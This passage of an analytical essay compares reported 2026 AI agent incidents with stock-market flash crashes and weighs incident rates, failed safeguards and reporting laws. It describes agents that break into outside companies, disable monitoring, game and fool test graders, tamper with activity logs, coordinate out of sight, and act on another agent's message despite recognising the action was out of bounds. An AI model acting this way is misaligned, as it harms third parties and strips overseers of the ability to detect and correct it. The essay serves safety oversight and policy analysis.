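In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked a software service two months before the Hugging Face incident, though it said they had carried out only "benign tasks". In October the Lithuanian broadcaster TV3 reported in *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* that OpenAI agents had disabled or disrupted monitoring during two internal programming tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a convincing explanation and was still trying to establish whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had some tendency to avoid oversight.

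### How people responded

The parallel with the markets is weakest in how people responded to small failures. In 2013 Berman dismissed the idea that small crashes were tremors before an earthquake, while OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records a temporary halt to training at Anthropic too. Exchanges stopped trading in single shares for a few minutes after a crash, but nobody paused fast trading as a whole to find out what was wrong with it.

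Company leaders also changed their public position. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes an earlier statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that much stronger regulation would depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger. On 12 September he and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). This fits what Hubinger and Shah expected of AI companies.

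Soares's doubts about governments have so far proved fairly accurate. By early September there were congressional letters and a bill to ban superintelligence, but no binding new federal rules. According to *САЩ започна разследване срещу OpenAI и Anthropic* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, a Federal Trade Commission official said the Hugging Face case had made the agency's decision to investigate AI developers more urgent. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. President Trump preferred voluntary standards.

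Commercial pressure also continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington a week after OpenAI's disclosure, pushing for the quick release of the company's latest model. The first pause did not solve the problem. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that OpenAI had paused training again by late September.

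The attack may have made an impression partly because people were ready for it. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues more generally that a warning works on people who have already thought about what it would mean. That was true of Angel, who saw a market-wide danger in the fall of one drug company's shares.

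Company planners have drawn a similar lesson. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that AI executives are rehearsing for a public revolt after a serious incident and want to shape the laws that would follow. Many unnamed insiders expected such an event within six to twelve months, but OpenAI says its exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable.

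### Misconfigured tests and mistyped orders

Anthropic attributes the three incidents it disclosed in July to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which left the models with internet access they should not have had. Like Berman's typing-error explanation, this one points to an ordinary human mistake and makes the system sound healthier than what happened suggests.

A misconfiguration probably explains why the models could reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. If similar mistakes led to different behaviour, the outcome depends on the model as well as the mistake. Arnuk similarly said that the damage from a mistyped order depends on the market that receives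 it.

The British case is a useful check because it involved no such error, so a better-configured test would not have prevented it. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still acted outside its instructions in about one run in 12.

In the markets, Berman pointed to human error when critics blamed the machines, but in OpenAI's case a critic thought the company was blaming the machine to cover for human error. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German broadcaster's media lab, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the talk of AI "going rogue" moved the blame from a botched experiment to the model.

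OpenAI's account supports both explanations. OpenAI admits that the agents had a strong tendency to cheat and to keep going when a task looked impossible, and that staff had not applied the company's usual safeguards to the test. The test was also flawed, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

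That is a large likelihood ratio, and it points to something staff could have checked beforehand. But investigators calculated the figures afterwards, from one incident. The comparison is also missing data on how often agents face impossible tasks without any trouble following.

### Which counts have a denominator

An incident count means little unless we also know how many times an incident could have happened. The table gives both numbers where they are available.

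| Count | Events | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 runs | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| OpenAI agents that joined the unapproved exchange | about 1,200 agents | tens of thousands of agents | at most about 1 in 17 |
| Anthropic, July review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, later review | 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
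| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, since 2022 | 30 incidents | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI agents uploading users' images to outside sites | 53 cases | unknown | unknown |

The 481 million figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and the last two rows come from ITWeb.

The rates differ by a factor of ten million, mostly because the denominators count different things. In the British tests, the model had internet access in every run. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone. Adding companies that hardly trade to a sample lowers the number of small crashes per share in the same way. The British figure is also imprecise. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

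Anthropic's four incidents are probably not independent. According to The Next Web, all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. They are closer to one observation than to four, just as the 444 small crashes in American Airlines shares on a single day are closer to one observation than to 444.

A raw count of incidents also gives little warning. Parekh relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If episodes are that common, one more is as uninformative as one more small crash in the Nanex catalogue. A change in their rate or severity would be more informative.

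OpenAI has some evidence of such a change. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and unapproved communication between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. The small-crash record contains no comparable rise before 6 May 2010. But OpenAI had improved its detection method with hindsight, much as Nanex chose its thresholds after the Flash Crash. A fair test would apply the same method to other training runs and see how often the rates rose without an attack.

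No AI incident has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no large event to compare the small ones with. Even if the Hugging Face attack counts as a large event, that is only one case.

### How many barriers remained

The barrier test is more useful here because it needs only one incident. The table shows what could have stopped the agents in two of the cases.

| Barrier | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
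|---|---|---|
| The model declines to attack a real target | Held for some agents, failed for about 700 | Varied between models |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Missing through a misconfiguration |
| Separation between agents | Failed | No joint action reported |
| The developer's usual safeguards | Not in use | Cyber safeguards not in use |
| The developer notices in time | Failed | Failed |
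| The outside organisation's defences | Failed at first, then shut the agents out | Failed |

Very little limited the damage in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The damage was also limited because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident aim of harming the company. Most of them had stopped suddenly on 12 July, and nobody knows why, according to 80,000 Hours. Without knowing the cause, we can't rely on the same thing happening again.

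Several barriers were missing because of how OpenAI ran the test. It had left out the protections that surround its products and wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning. After the attack, it found that the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but if these estimates are roughly right, one decision about how to run a test removed two strong barriers. The barriers on 6 May 2010 also failed together because they shared a weakness.

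Knight Capital's unconnected account limit is a closer match for the monitoring failure than the mini flash crashes are, because OpenAI had a monitor but had not connected it to this test.

OpenAI and Knight also both responded to earlier warnings by fixing only the problem they had found. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, closed off the access they knew about, and let testing resume. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were, and the agents were in contact again by 8 July. After its 2011 loss, Knight fixed the immediate fault without asking what else could fail in the same way.

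The events of May and June were therefore precursors in the full sense, because they shared a causal path with the larger July attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. This is better evidence of a missed warning than anything in the trading record before the Flash Crash, where the small crashes and the large one had different triggers. It doesn't establish whether the July attack is itself a precursor of something worse.

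### Many agents acting together

In the markets, the number of stocks falling at once was a more promising warning sign than the number of small crashes. The AI equivalent is the number of agents acting together. A list of incidents gives the Hugging Face attack, which involved 700 agents, the same weight as a run in which one agent wandered onto the internet.

Like the high-frequency traders in the Brogaard team's study, OpenAI's agents behaved differently in a group. They divided up the work and shared their findings. One agent produced reasoning that an action was outside its instructions, then took the action after another agent sent a message telling it to. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this behavior.

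About 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack. Some refused to join, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. But many of the agents ran on the same model, so they probably had the same weaknesses. In Johnson's simulations, traders moved the price furthest when many of them used the same few strategies.

For this reason it would help to know how many further agents each newcomer drew in. Sornette and von der Becke thought the equivalent figure was the real warning sign in trading. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents had joined within three hours, which suggests fast growth, but some may have found the channel without being drawn in by another agent.

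### Where the comparison breaks down

Prices usually recover at least partly after a small crash, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades, but no one can undo a data theft. The Hugging Face attack exposed only limited private data, though the same behaviour at a hospital or a bank could do permanent harm.

AI systems also change much faster than stock exchanges. The Nanex catalogue covers five years in which exchanges matched orders in basically the same way, yet its base rate was still unreliable. An incident rate measured on one AI model is a poor guide to the rate for the next. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. A long run without serious incidents would be weak reassurance if the models at the end were far more capable than those at the start.

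Another difference is who holds the records. Nanex could search the public feed without permission from the SEC or the exchanges. AI companies hold nearly all the records of what their agents do, and they decide what to publish. By 24 July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had six days of supervised access, and their investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Attack Surface AI cites an anonymous OpenAI insider who claimed that related incidents had been happening for a while.

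The nearest equivalent to Nanex's search came on 4 September, when independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June. The researchers could find the edits only because the wiki is public.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and found its fourth case while preparing transcripts for METR. Some of the apparent surge since July must therefore come from searching. Circuit breakers had a similar effect on reports of share crashes.

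An AI agent may also behave differently when it expects someone to check, whereas a share price falls whether or not Nanex is recording it. At OpenAI, some agents concluded that the scoring system would examine their work for cheating, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. According to 80,000 Hours, some also tried to tamper with records of their activity. A low incident count could therefore mean that the agents are well behaved or that they are good at avoiding detection.

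The opposite bias exists too, because developers or testers in the three cases had deliberately set agents to work on hacking with reduced safeguards. The rates from those cases probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, and autumn 2008 was similarly unrepresentative of trading.

### What incident reports would have to record

Small AI incidents would be informative about large ones only if reports included the kinds of details that market researchers had to reconstruct, often years later.

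| What to record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| The number of comparable runs, and how staff searched them | A rate instead of a bare count |
| The model, and which safeguards were on | Separating a riskier model from a looser test |
| How many agents took part, and how they influenced one another | Seeing whether failures are starting to spread |
| Which barriers failed, which held, and whether anyone knows why | Judging how close the incident came to something worse |
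| When staff first saw a sign, and when they understood it | Finding warnings that the organisation missed |
| Cases where agents refused, or staff stopped them early | A base rate for events that came to nothing |

Public registers do not collect the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate. The OECD's monitor sorts cases into incidents and hazards, using summaries written by AI. It and the Vienna database are useful lists of examples, but a register that relies on published cases can't recover figures that companies haven't disclosed.

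The main reporting rules adopted in 2025 require some of this information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law does not require developers to report the number of comparable runs or which safeguards held.

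Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a very large scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but a company could argue that it doesn't.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signatories have to supply the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause including any safeguards that failed, and patterns such as data on near misses. But they only have to supply these when they report a serious incident, so near misses that lead to nothing can still go unreported. Under either set of rules, OpenAI would probably not have had to report what its staff saw in late May, when an agent reached the internet and harmed nobody.
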